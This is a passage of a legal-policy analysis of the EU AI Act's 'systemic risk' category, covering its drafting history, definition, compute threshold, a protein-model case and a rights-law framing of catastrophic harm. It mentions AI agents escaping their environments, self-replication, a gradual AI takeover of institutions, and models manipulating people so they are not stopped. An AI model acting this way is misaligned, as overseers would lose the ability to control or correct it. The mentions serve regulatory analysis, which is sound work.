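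The final trilogue opened at 3 p.m. on 6 December, and the negotiators settled the rules on models within the first 22 hours. Parliament only partly prevailed over the three governments, although Agence Europe judged that its approach "seems to have prevailed". It got binding duties, including risk assessment and adversarial testing, but the risk duties covered only a handful of models, not every foundation model as it had wanted. The three governments did not get self-regulation, but codes became the main way for companies to show compliance. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) adds that most open-source models were exempt from the obligations, though those with systemic risk were not.

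A word in the definition of systemic risk changed as lawyers edited the text into early 2024. The 6 December version required a significant market impact resulting from the model's reach "and" its negative effects on the listed interests. In the adopted definition, quoted in full in *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act* (Calvet-Bademunt and Barata, 2024), the impact can come from reach "or" from those effects. On its face this is broader, because a risk can qualify even if the model is not widely used.

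### What the drafters borrowed

Some of the borrowing from platform law is documented. In October the presidency wanted a register of approved outside testers, "building on the model of 'trusted-flaggers' under the DSA". Trusted flaggers are organisations whose reports of illegal content platforms must handle first. Under a recital in the November note, very large platforms that build a model into their service would be presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties if they followed the Digital Services Act, unless "significant systemic risks" appeared that the older law didn't cover. This rule makes sense only if the drafters expected the systemic risks in the two laws to largely overlap. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata, who work on free expression, point out that the presumption survived into the final Act. They fear that the older law's problems came with it, since under both laws the Commission,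 a political body, enforces a vague duty that could be used to restrict speech.

Other borrowings are visible only in the wording, most clearly those from the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 competition law that puts extra duties on "gatekeeper" platforms. Its thresholds for gatekeepers include 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, the same numbers as in the October note. Only the 45 million figure also appears in the Digital Services Act. A gatekeeper must have "a significant impact on the internal market", a phrase repeated in the November draft. Both texts let a company rebut the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate that, exceptionally" it should not apply. The drafts don't credit the Digital Markets Act, but the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. Kutterer also sees elements of both platform laws in the deal and traces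 the rebuttal procedure to the Digital Markets Act.

The catastrophic risks have another origin, which the drafters identified in the December recital as "international approaches". The phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU and 28 countries endorsed at a British summit on AI safety on 1 November 2023. Most of the remaining list, including weapons, self-replication and harmful bias, follows a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments had issued two days earlier. That code resembles the promises seven US companies made to the White House in July 2023, which already listed self-replicating models together with bias and discrimination.

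The mix of concerns about fundamental rights and catastrophic harm in Recital 110 therefore came from an international list, in which AI companies and governments had already combined the two. Drafters attached that list to a definition worded like the Digital Services Act.

Why they called the category "systemic risk" remains unclear. The published drafts come without minutes or notes explaining the choice, and the October note uses the term without explanation. Kutterer suggests three likely reasons: the pressure to reach a deal quickly, the prominent debate about existential risk, and the resemblance to the systemic risks of content moderation under the Digital Services Act. The third is the most convincing explanation for the name itself, because the Commission was then enforcing the Digital Services Act, which uses the term repeatedly, and the October note cites that Act as a model.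 But this evidence is circumstantial, and *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey 2025) shows that the term was also widely used elsewhere, for example in a 2003 OECD report on threats to health, transport and telecommunications.

### Who asked for a top tier

AI safety organisations made the most direct case for a separate class. RCG, a Spanish-speaking group that works on global catastrophic risks, asked for a subset of foundation models called "frontier models", defined at first by computation and subject to particularly strict rules even when open source. It also wanted an AI Office that would assess large-scale risks. RCG argued that tiers would ease worries about the burden on everyone else, which was useful to the presidency because it needed a compromise.

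For the definition of frontier models, RCG referred readers to a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including academics and AI company staff. Kutterer quotes that paper's "simple approach", a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations, above which a model might have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The November draft used the same number, but so did a US executive order of 30 October 2023, so it is impossible to tell from the number alone whose advice the drafters took. Still, the idea of defining the tier by computation, rather than by number of users as in the Digital Services Act, came from people worried about severe dangers.

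Rights groups had less reason to want a top tier. The AI Now brief of April 2023, which Gebru signed, called for a broad definition of general-purpose AI because the harms it described, such as bias absorbed from training data, were not confined to the largest models. In the autumn, European Digital Rights and its allies focused on other parts of the Act, such as limits on facial recognition and on police and border authorities' use of AI. An open letter from researchers, think tanks and civil society organisations did support the tiers in the Spanish plan, but mainly because the alternative was self-regulation, which would have meant almost no rules.

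The Commission and the Spanish presidency promoted the tiers, and Parliament accepted them in exchange for binding rules. Their stated reasons were that the most capable models might do things nobody yet understood, and that smaller companies building on a model could not fix its faults themselves.

### What the name was worth in the bargain

The top tier had three names in about six weeks. It was "very capable" in October, "high-impact" in early November and "with systemic risk" by the end of that month. France and Germany had objected that the Act should regulate risk and not technology. The last name partly answered them because it described a danger, though nobody is on record as having chosen it for that reason. The test for entering the tier was still capability.

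The term "systemic risk" also let the parties agree on a name while disagreeing about what it covered. Parliament could point to its list of protected interests in the definition, and safety organisations could point to the class of frontier models and the recital about control. The Commission gained a new office and could use a method it already knew. Members of Parliament who cared most about discrimination would probably have resisted "catastrophic risk", and "fundamental rights risk" would not have described biological weapons well.

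A 2023 Commission study on Russian disinformation, which Kutterer discusses, suggests how the two concerns might be measured on one scale. In the study, the more dangerous a piece of content was, the fewer people had to see it before the risk became systemic. By the same reasoning, weapons instructions that a model gives to ten people might count as a systemic risk, and so might a mild bias that reaches ten million. There is no sign that the negotiators relied on the study, and it deals with posts on platforms, which are more public than a model's answers usually are.

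### From uses to models

The Act specifies which activities are high-risk and lists what providers must do, so a company that makes a CV-ranking tool can read its duties in advance. Its systemic-risk rules cover a class of models and leave providers to do much of the work of identifying the dangers, often before anyone has used the model.

The November draft described models with systemic risk as ones whose outputs "may not be known and understood" at the time of release. Carey argues that systemic risk therefore serves as a stand-in for uncertainty, and that the Act gives up proportionality by dividing models into only two groups, those with systemic risk and those without. Kutterer argues that the Act did not abandon its risk-based approach, because systemic risks by their nature aren't tied to one application, so a law that covers them has to look beyond individual uses.

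Carey is right about how models are classified as posing systemic risk. Computation is at best a rough sign of danger, and a provider above the threshold has to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception. But the rules that apply after classification have some of the proportionality Carey finds lacking, because the drafts required measures under the codes of practice to match the severity and probability of each risk.

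Carey's other criticism concerns finished products, which can turn a model's weaknesses into large-scale harm without falling into any high-risk category. The October plan addressed this with a third tier for widely used systems, but that tier was gone by 28 November. The November draft still had a threshold of business users for models. In the final Act, the numbers of business users and end users are only criteria that the Commission may consider when deciding whether to add a model to the top tier. Under the October thresholds, the provider of a companion chatbot with 50 million registered users would have had to assess systemic risks even if the chatbot ran on a fairly weak model, whereas the adopted Act does not impose that duty on the basis of the chatbot's user numbers alone.

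## The AI Act's definition, clause by clause

Article 51 of the AI Act determines which models belong in the top tier, and Article 3(65) defines the systemic risks that their providers have to look for. A model usually enters the tier because of the amount of computation used to train it, and its provider then has to work out which systemic risks it poses. The two provisions are easy to confuse because the Act calls the tier "GPAI models with systemic risk", which implies that someone has already found a systemic risk in each model.

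The definition is one long sentence. In the European Commission's edition of Article 3, a systemic risk has to meet four conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models.
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market".
- This impact comes from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to one of five interests: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and "the society as a whole".
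- It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

The same article defines a risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A small chance of an engineered pandemic and a near-certain but milder harm to job applicants can therefore both be serious risks. Whether either is systemic depends on the four conditions.

### What the four conditions require

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" GPAI models. This standard rises whenever somebody releases a better model. Suppose a model was the best in 2024 at finding security holes in software, and a dozen newer models now beat it. Its capabilities no longer match the most advanced, so on a literal reading the risk of somebody hacking with it is no longer systemic, even if hospitals still run the software it can break into. Carey makes a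 similar complaint, calling the definition recursive. The article also leaves open whether a model has to match the frontier in general or only in one dangerous field, though a model that outperforms every rival in virology but writes poor French should surely count.

The words "specific to" tie the risk to a model's high-impact capabilities. Read strictly, they exclude any risk that weaker models also pose. That might exclude most discrimination from the definition, since small and old models are also biased. The people drafting the Code of Practice later argued about how strictly to read the phrase.

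The condition about the Union market could exclude harm that has no obvious commercial side. For example, immigration authorities might use a model to summarise asylum claims, and the summaries might omit evidence of torture more often for some nationalities. The people affected aren't buying or selling anything. Palumbo suggests that the reference to the market may simply reflect the Act's legal basis. The EU adopted both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to harmonise national rules for the sake of the internal market. On this reading, harm to society that affects the market only indirectly would also count. This is probably right, because otherwise there would have been little point in naming fundamental rights in the same sentence. The word "Union" may still exclude some harms that fall entirely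 outside Europe.

Read literally, the word "or" means that a market impact from reach alone is enough to meet this condition. For example, if thousands of European companies used accounting software built on one model, an update that made it misread invoices would lose them money without harming anyone's health, safety or rights. But misreading invoices has little to do with frontier capabilities, so this risk would probably fail the first condition. It's hard to think of many risks that would qualify through reach alone.

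The five interests exclude very little. The final definition omits the environment and democracy, which Parliament's 2023 text had named, but "the society as a whole" can easily include elections and perhaps pollution. Palumbo observes that the list looks closed, but that this last item may make it open in effect, even to long-term consequences such as unemployment and inequality. The list also sets no minimum size for a harm. A single violation of one person's privacy is a negative effect on fundamental rights, so only the other conditions can exclude small cases.

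Article 3 doesn't define "value chain" or "at scale", the terms used in the definition's last condition. Bias fits this condition well, because a model's bias carries over into the recruitment tools that other companies build on it. A biological weapon fits less well, because someone might get help with it directly from the provider's own chatbot, and the harm would then spread through the air rather than through products. One can answer that the model's ability to help does spread along the value chain, since every product built on the model might offer that help.

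Loss of control is harder still, because a model could escape from its developer's computers before any customer has used it. But the condition requires only that the risk "can" spread, so a model the company intends to release may qualify. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that even models they never release publicly may fall under the Act. If that is correct, it still has to be explained what the value chain of an unreleased model is.

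So the capabilities condition suits catastrophic risks, and the value-chain condition suits discrimination. If a court applied both strictly, the category would cover only dangers that are unique to frontier models and also spread through many products. Automated hacking would still qualify, but ordinary bias and an escape from the laboratory might not. A court would probably read the conditions more generously, partly because of Recital 110.

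### The list in Recital 110

The European Commission's edition of the recital begins with broad kinds of harm, such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists dangers that "international approaches" had already identified:

- deliberate misuse, and problems of control when a model doesn't follow human intent
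- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, including lower barriers to making or obtaining weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities
- models that control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias and discrimination that put "individuals, communities or societies" at risk
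- disinformation and harm to privacy that threaten democratic values and human rights
- an event that sets off a chain reaction and harms up to a whole city, field of activity or community

The recital doesn't rank these dangers, and it states that the list is incomplete. Only the last item resembles the financial meaning of systemic risk. According to the recital, the risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach. They also depend on its reliability, fairness, security and autonomy, the tools it can use, how its provider releases it, and whether users can remove its safeguards.

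The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding legal force and can't justify a departure from the provisions themselves. Recital 110 therefore could not bring discrimination into the systemic risk category if Article 3(65) clearly excluded it. But the article is unclear, and it mentions fundamental rights, so the recital is strong evidence that lawmakers meant the category to cover at least some discrimination. The provider still has to check each risk against the article, including those involving weapons and self-replication, so a biased output is not automatically a systemic risk.

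### How a model enters the top tier

Only general-purpose models can fall into the tier. Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" and the ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Because these are difficult to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) propose a rough test, under which a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, even if its training took ten times as many operations, because it does only one task.

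The threshold for the top tier is a hundred times higher. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a GPAI model belongs in that tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The July 2026 amendments did not change this number.

Providers can estimate the number from their hardware or from the architecture of the model. Take a company that trains a model on 5,000 chips for 50 days. Each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the company assumes that they achieve 40% of that. Fifty days is 4.32 million seconds:

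5,000 chips × 4,320,000 seconds × 10¹⁵ operations × 0.4 ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations

Recital 111 counts all computation intended to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that an AI model writes). The company seems to be just under the threshold, but if it uses the same chips for ten more days to produce practice problems and train the model on them, the total rises to about 1.04 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies.

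Article 52 requires the provider to notify the AI Office within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces the recital that explains this duty. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the tier and keep it up to date. A provider can contest the presumption by demonstrating from the model's capabilities that it does not present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Classifying a model and identifying its risks overlap here, because the company has to discuss risks to leave the tier.

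The Commission can also put a model in the tier itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It has to find that the model has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives seven criteria for this decision:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
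- the computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example
- results on benchmarks and other tests, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- reach in the internal market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

Carey points out that nothing in the annex explains how to weigh one criterion against another.

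The criteria on users are hard to reconcile with Article 3(65), which defines systemic risks as "specific to" frontier capabilities. Suppose 60,000 European companies use a cheap and fairly weak chatbot model. The Commission could probably designate it for its impact, and Recital 111 supports this by treating significant reach as an alternative to high capabilities. Read literally, the Act would then give the provider all the duties of the top tier, including assessing systemic risks, but the model would have no such risks to assess because it lacks frontier capabilities. Lawmakers can hardly have intended this. Either the Commission should not designate such models, or "specific to" must have a looser meaning than it seems to.

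So far, governments and companies have worried more about models that enter the tier automatically. Carey estimated in 2025 that about 25 models had passed 10²⁵ operations. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). He had reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher prominent in AI safety debates, also supported a revision.

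The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that updates details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. A higher threshold would fit Article 3(64), since the tier is supposed to contain models at the frontier. But it could also exclude models that are still dangerous, such as one that could help somebody attack a power grid, because many others now have the same capability.

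### How close the two laws are

The only technical element in the AI Act's definition is the reference to capabilities, and even this depends on what other companies have released. CMPF's description of the definition as "precise technical terms" is therefore too generous. The AI Act fines in the table come from Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
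|---|---|---|
| Definition of systemic risk | None, only a list of areas in Article 34 | Article 3(65) |
| Protected interests | Four groups, including fundamental rights, elections, public security and public health | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole |
| Threshold | 45 million monthly users in the EU | 10²⁵ training operations (a presumption), or designation by the Commission |
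| How harm spreads | From a platform to its users, for example through a recommender | From a model through the products that companies build on it |
| Who supervises | Commission; fines up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Commission, through the AI Office; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

Palumbo argues that the two laws share one regulatory model despite these differences. They protect largely the same interests, and harm from a chatbot may affect society in much the same way as harm from a social network, even though it spreads differently. Both laws single out products that other activities depend on, much as they depend on roads or electricity. In Palumbo's view, "systemic" can describe both risks that come from such a technical system and risks to a social one, such as public debate.

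Palumbo's main argument concerns the "quasi-regulatory" power that both laws give companies. Companies must protect values that have no settled legal meaning, such as public security, and decide how to balance them against other people's rights. For example, a provider might make its model refuse detailed questions about viruses because the AI Act requires it to reduce risks. This would restrict what a legitimate researcher can learn, even though no law forbids the answer. The Commission can influence the decision before and after the company makes it, so outsiders may not be able to tell how much of it was the company's own. Palumbo leaves open whether a democracy should delegate such choices to companies at all.

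This account of the method is more convincing than Palumbo's reading of the definition, mainly because the Digital Services Act has no equivalent of the AI Act's condition about frontier capabilities. Palumbo discusses capabilities mostly as a way to select models and as part of how risks spread, but Article 3(65) also uses them to limit which risks count. If a platform shows well-paid jobs mostly to men, the scale of the effect can make the risk systemic. A provider whose model has the same bias may be able to argue that the bias has nothing to do with the model's advanced capabilities. Two companies could therefore follow the same procedure and owe different duties for the same kind of discrimination.

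### Uncertainty as part of the law

Carey, who sees systemic risk as a stand-in for uncertainty, has a more basic objection. People normally expect to know in advance what a law requires of them. Here, scientists, companies and the Commission have to decide later what the category covers, and they may have to revise their answer every few years. Carey calls this the institutionalisation of uncertainty.

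Carey gives the example of EU rules on the mesh of fishing nets, which were meant to let small fish escape because scientists believed this would protect stocks. Experts later questioned the policy because catching the largest fish removed those most likely to produce large offspring. Those rules at least started from a definite scientific view, whereas there is little settled science on systemic risk, and regulators have to find experts while the experts are still working out what to study.

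When companies fill in the definition, Carey expects them to favour risks that they can measure with technical tests. A laboratory can test whether a model gives correct answers about dangerous viruses, but it is much harder to test whether the model will weaken public debate over ten years. The Act's broad category could therefore become narrow in practice without an amendment.

Carey also applies the criticism to the threshold, which is derived from past models and so doesn't show companies what risks future ones pose. That is true, but the threshold is meant to classify models, not describe their risks, and its results are fairly predictable. The company with 5,000 chips can work out before it starts whether 60 days of training will put its model in the top tier. The uncertainty comes afterwards, when the company has to decide which dangers are systemic. Some of that uncertainty was probably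 unavoidable, but lawmakers could have met part of Carey's objection by naming a few risks that every provider has to assess and leaving the rest open, rather than leaving the Code of Practice to name them.

### A protein model outside the category

Biological weapons are the least controversial example of a systemic risk, but a model that might help somebody make them can still fall outside the rules. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith et al., 2026) examines ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale released in 2024. A biologist can give ESM3 part of a protein, or keywords for what the protein should do, and the model fills in the missing parts. This helps researchers design proteins for new medicines and other uses, but it might also help somebody alter a toxin or a virus.

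Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Small improvements matter because an attacker has to succeed at every step. In an example with invented numbers, if each step has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack has a less than 1% chance. Raising the chance to 70% for four of the steps increases the overall chance to about 3%.

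But the evidence that ESM3 improves the odds is thin. Qureshi and colleagues rated the steps by judgement, using the model's documentation, and acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether such tools add much to the danger today. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, which describes the version anyone can download, says the company removed data on viruses from the training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US list of dangerous agents and toxins. That should make the open version less useful to an attacker, at least until someone retrains it with other data.

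The provider has a duty to assess the danger under the top-tier rules only if ESM3 is a general-purpose model, however great the danger is. The Act is ambiguous on this. One recital suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data in the usual way, should count as general, and even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. But the next recital lists text, audio, images and video as typical outputs. The Commission's guidelines require a model to produce language, or images or video from text, and ESM3 produces proteins. They also exclude models that only simulate weather or physical systems, and ESM3 seems similar.

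Qureshi and colleagues regard the language requirement as the main obstacle because they put the smallest version's training compute at 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, well above the Commission's threshold of 10²³. But Biohub's *ESM3*, the developers' own announcement, gives over 10²⁴ as the figure for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The model card puts the small version's training data at 771 billion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, one pass through that data takes some 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, so reaching 10²³ would take about 15 passes. The small version, which is open and worries Qureshi and colleagues most because anyone can copy it, therefore probably fails both parts of the Commission's test.

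Under the guidelines, a model can exceptionally be general-purpose without passing the test. The guidelines also aren't binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission could therefore decide that designing proteins, predicting their structure and describing their function are sufficiently distinct tasks, and then designate ESM3 under Annex XIII. The annex's reference to biological sequences suggests that lawmakers had biology in mind. But the annex applies only to general-purpose models, so the Commission would still have to decide first that ESM3 is one.

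Qureshi and colleagues favour combining designation with revised guidelines. That would be quick, but it would stretch "general-purpose" to include a model that cannot write a sentence, and companies that simulate weather or materials might reasonably ask whether their models could be designated next. Amending Article 51 to let the Commission designate dangerous specialist models directly would be clearer but much slower. The EU could also regulate such models through export controls or its proposed law on biotechnology. The problem extends beyond ESM3, which is no longer the newest model of its kind. Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* describes ESMFold2, a later open-source tool from Biohub.

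## Whether mass harm and loss of control can be stated as harm to rights

Article 3(65) lists fundamental rights, public health, safety and public security as separate items, but in an engineered pandemic they would overlap almost completely. The Charter protects the right to life, so a virus that killed a million people in the EU would end a million lives that the Charter protects. If this reasoning holds, the systemic-risk category has the single purpose of protecting Charter rights, and concerns about discrimination and catastrophe fall under different articles of the same Charter.

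The argument for joining the two concerns has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The Charter protects life, physical and mental integrity, and people's right to take part in governing themselves.
2. Public authorities have to guard against foreseeable threats to these rights, including threats from private companies.
3. An engineered pandemic, or an AI that humans can no longer control, would destroy these rights for a huge number of people at once.
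4. Preventing such a catastrophe is therefore part of protecting fundamental rights.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk already mentions public health, so it covers a pandemic whether or not mass harm counts as harm to rights. The question matters more when protecting rights and preventing catastrophe compete. An official who moves staff from work on bias to work on biological weapons is choosing between rights if catastrophe is a rights issue. Otherwise, rights groups can complain that the official has taken staff away from rights altogether.

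Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make the fullest legal case for stating mass harm as harm to rights. They combine the right to life with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. They conclude that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They also write that the AI Act doesn't address the risk of AI escaping human control, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Recital 110.

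### From a rubbish tip to the climate

Most of the European case law on guarding against threats comes from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU court. It applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that binds every EU member state but not the EU itself. But under Article 52 of the Charter, a Charter right that corresponds to a Convention right has the same meaning and scope, so the court's rulings on the right to life also affect EU law.

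In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that states must take appropriate steps to protect life in any activity, public or not, and above all in dangerous industries, according to InforMEA's summary of the ruling. The case arose from an accidental methane explosion at a rubbish tip in a suburb of Istanbul in April 1993. The explosion caused a landslide that buried slum housing below the tip and killed 39 people, including nine relatives of the man who brought the case.

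The registry of the European Court of Human Rights (2025) lists later examples in its guide to environmental cases, including a reservoir that flooded part of a city and a private metal plant where workers breathed asbestos. A state needs rules on the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of such activities, and its officials have to enforce them. The state can breach its duty even if nobody dies, provided it exposed people to a serious risk. A government that wanted to regulate AI laboratories could start with rules on the same topics.

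The climate cases took the duty further. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little about global warming. The judges required states to adopt and apply measures capable of limiting the "existing and potentially irreversible, future effects" of climate change. They left states wide discretion over the means but much less over whether to have adequate targets. They found a violation of the right to private and family life, not the right to life, though they accepted that climate change can kill.

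### Threats with no track record

Scientists understood the danger in all these cases. Rotting rubbish was well known to give off methane, and the judges in the Swiss case could rely on the UN's climate panel. The Court requires a risk to life to be "real and immediate", or "real and imminent" in climate cases. "Real" means serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and imminence includes closeness in space and time.

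A pandemic that somebody engineers with an AI model's help might pass this test. Pandemics happen, and terrorists have used nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, so the uncertain part is how much the model adds to the risk. Loss of control would be less likely to pass. Small failures of control are easy to prove because agents escaped their environments in the summer of 2026, but no court could infer from those escapes how likely a permanent loss of control is. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers said AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey asked whether such a catastrophe was plausible, so a court couldn't use it to establish how probable one is.

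Druzin and colleagues reply that the "real and immediate" test comes from policing cases about whether officers should have protected a particular person from a particular attacker, and that it suits threats to everyone poorly. They prefer the approach of the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a worldwide treaty on civil and political rights and asks states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats". In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Committee considered dangers from rising seas that were 10 to 15 years away. It has also explicitly endorsed precaution, but only for environmental harm and unsustainable development. Druzin and colleagues argue for extending this approach to AI, which no court has done.

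The European Court of Human Rights relaxed its standard of proof in 2025 in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, which concerned decades of illegal waste dumping near Naples. The residents did not have to prove that a particular pollutant had caused a particular illness. But the authorities had long known about the dumping, and the applicants lived in the affected area, so the uncertainty was about what the waste had done to them. With loss of control, it is uncertain whether the danger exists at all on the scale people fear.

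Rights law and the AI Act differ most in how they treat probability. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes "harm" as the concept that connects legal values such as rights to the Act's calculation of probability and severity. Suppose a pandemic that would kill 10 million people in the EU has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, the same as from a faulty product that reliably kills 1,000 people a year. An official who multiplies probability by severity would treat the two dangers as equally serious, but a human rights judge would find the faulty product much easier to deal with, because there are actual victims and the state could have known about them.

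Some people think even a duty to consider such small chances goes too far. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that regulation should wait until regulators know more, because the benefits of AI are certain while the existential danger is disputed. They respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, who makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a fair response, but it doesn't settle how much to spend. The Strasbourg court says that the duty to protect life must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities.

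Much of this dispute matters less for the AI Act than it seems to, because the EU's lawmakers have already acted. They need only show that precaution *allowed* them to act, while Druzin and colleagues have to show that it *obliges* states to do so. It is well established that precaution allows action. In a 1998 case about the ban on British beef during the BSE crisis, the Court of Justice held that EU institutions may take measures against risks to human health before "the reality and seriousness of those risks become fully apparent".

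### Who owes the duty, and to whom

Druzin and colleagues accept that an AI company has no duty under international human rights law to take precautions against extinction. As under the Charter, the company's duties have to come from a statute such as the AI Act.

A government's duty also largely stops at its borders. Six young Portuguese people complained to the Court in Strasbourg about the emissions of Portugal and 32 other countries. In 2024 the Court accepted that climate change was "of a truly existential nature for humankind" but refused to hear the complaints against the 32, because the applicants lived in Portugal. Likewise, someone in Lisbon probably couldn't bring a case against France over a dangerous model from a Paris laboratory. They could complain that Portugal had failed to protect them, but Portugal has no power over what the laboratory does before release. Other human rights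 bodies interpret the duty more broadly, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that states can be responsible for serious environmental damage abroad. In Europe, the gap is a good argument for regulating at EU level, where one authority can deal with both countries.

Harm to people who don't exist yet is more difficult to state as harm to rights. The Charter's preamble mentions responsibilities towards future generations but gives them no rights. In the Swiss case the judges stressed "intergenerational burden-sharing", a phrase that the University of Auckland's *What does the European Court of Human Rights KlimaSeniorinnen judgment mean* describes as newly coined. But they also said that a state's legal obligations under the Convention extend to people who are alive now. They were strict even about claims from living people. The European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber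 rulings in the climate change cases* notes that the four women who applied as individuals did not qualify as victims, and only their association could go ahead.

### An internal-market law and national security

The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An attack with a biological weapon is surely a matter of national security, so one might doubt that a law on the internal market can deal with it.

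This doubt is mostly misplaced, because the EU already regulates the sale of firearms and of chemicals that people can turn into explosives under the treaty article on which the AI Act rests. The Czech Republic challenged the stricter firearms rules that followed the 2015 Paris attacks, arguing that their real aim was to fight terrorism. The Court of Justice upheld the rules in 2019 because a law that improves the internal market may also serve public security. In much the same way, the EU can regulate the sale of a commercial AI model that could help somebody make a virus.

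Because of the exclusion, the AI Act would not apply if a defence ministry lost control of a system that it used only for military purposes, however many people died. The Strasbourg duty under the right to life might well apply, since the Court's list of dangerous activities includes British nuclear weapons tests and the secret production of rocket fuel under Serbia's intelligence service.

### What the right to life doesn't count

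In 1984, the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. With a world population of 8 billion, the first kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills 80 million more. Someone who counts violations of the right to life would say the second war is about 1% worse. Parfit thought it was far worse, because it also ends everything humans might have gone on to do, and many people who work on catastrophic risk agree.

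The case law on climate does not help with extinction. Someone born in 2090 into a much hotter world could, in principle, have a complaint about it, but the people who would have lived after an extinction never exist, so nobody has taken a right from them. Druzin and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes the loss of humanity's "potential for desirable future development". But they argue from the right to life, which protects people rather than that potential.

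*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) argues that governments could still switch off a future AI that had legal rights, partly because humans have a right to protection from AI "as individuals, as members of communities, and as a species". The claim about individuals is solid. For the species, Alexander and Simon rely mainly on the idea that extinction would probably be a crime against humanity. But that crime exists to punish people for attacks on civilians, so it is a strange fit for an accidental extinction, which would also leave no court to try the case.

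Remedies have the same weakness. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares advanced AI with nuclear power, where a 1957 US law limits what the industry must pay after an accident. The limit helps victims get money quickly, but the damage could be much larger than the compensation. After extinction there would be nobody to compensate, so a court could help only by acting beforehand.

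Lasting loss of control might not kill anybody. AI models could gradually take over the work of ministries, banks and armies until no human institution could overrule them, while keeping everyone healthy and fairly rich. Elections could still be held, including the European and municipal elections in which the Charter guarantees a vote and the free legislative elections guaranteed by a protocol to the Convention. A good lawyer would argue that a vote with no effect on how a country is run isn't a real vote, and the European Court of Human Rights does insist that rights be practical and effective. But that complaint would be about one right among many, whereas people who fear this outcome care about something larger, which is that humans could never reverse the handover of control.

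Mass killing can easily be described as harm to rights, and so can an uncontrolled AI killing or coercing people. Describing extinction and permanent disempowerment this way leaves out part of what makes them distinctive. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk may still cover that part through its reference to "the society as a whole".

### Manipulation and concentrated power

Harmful manipulation is one of the risks that every signatory of the Code of Practice's safety chapter must assess. Rights lawyers had reason to want it included because they see it as a threat to freedom of thought, free information and fair elections. It also matters to people who worry about loss of control, because a model, or a person using one, could manipulate humans into helping when they would otherwise stop it.

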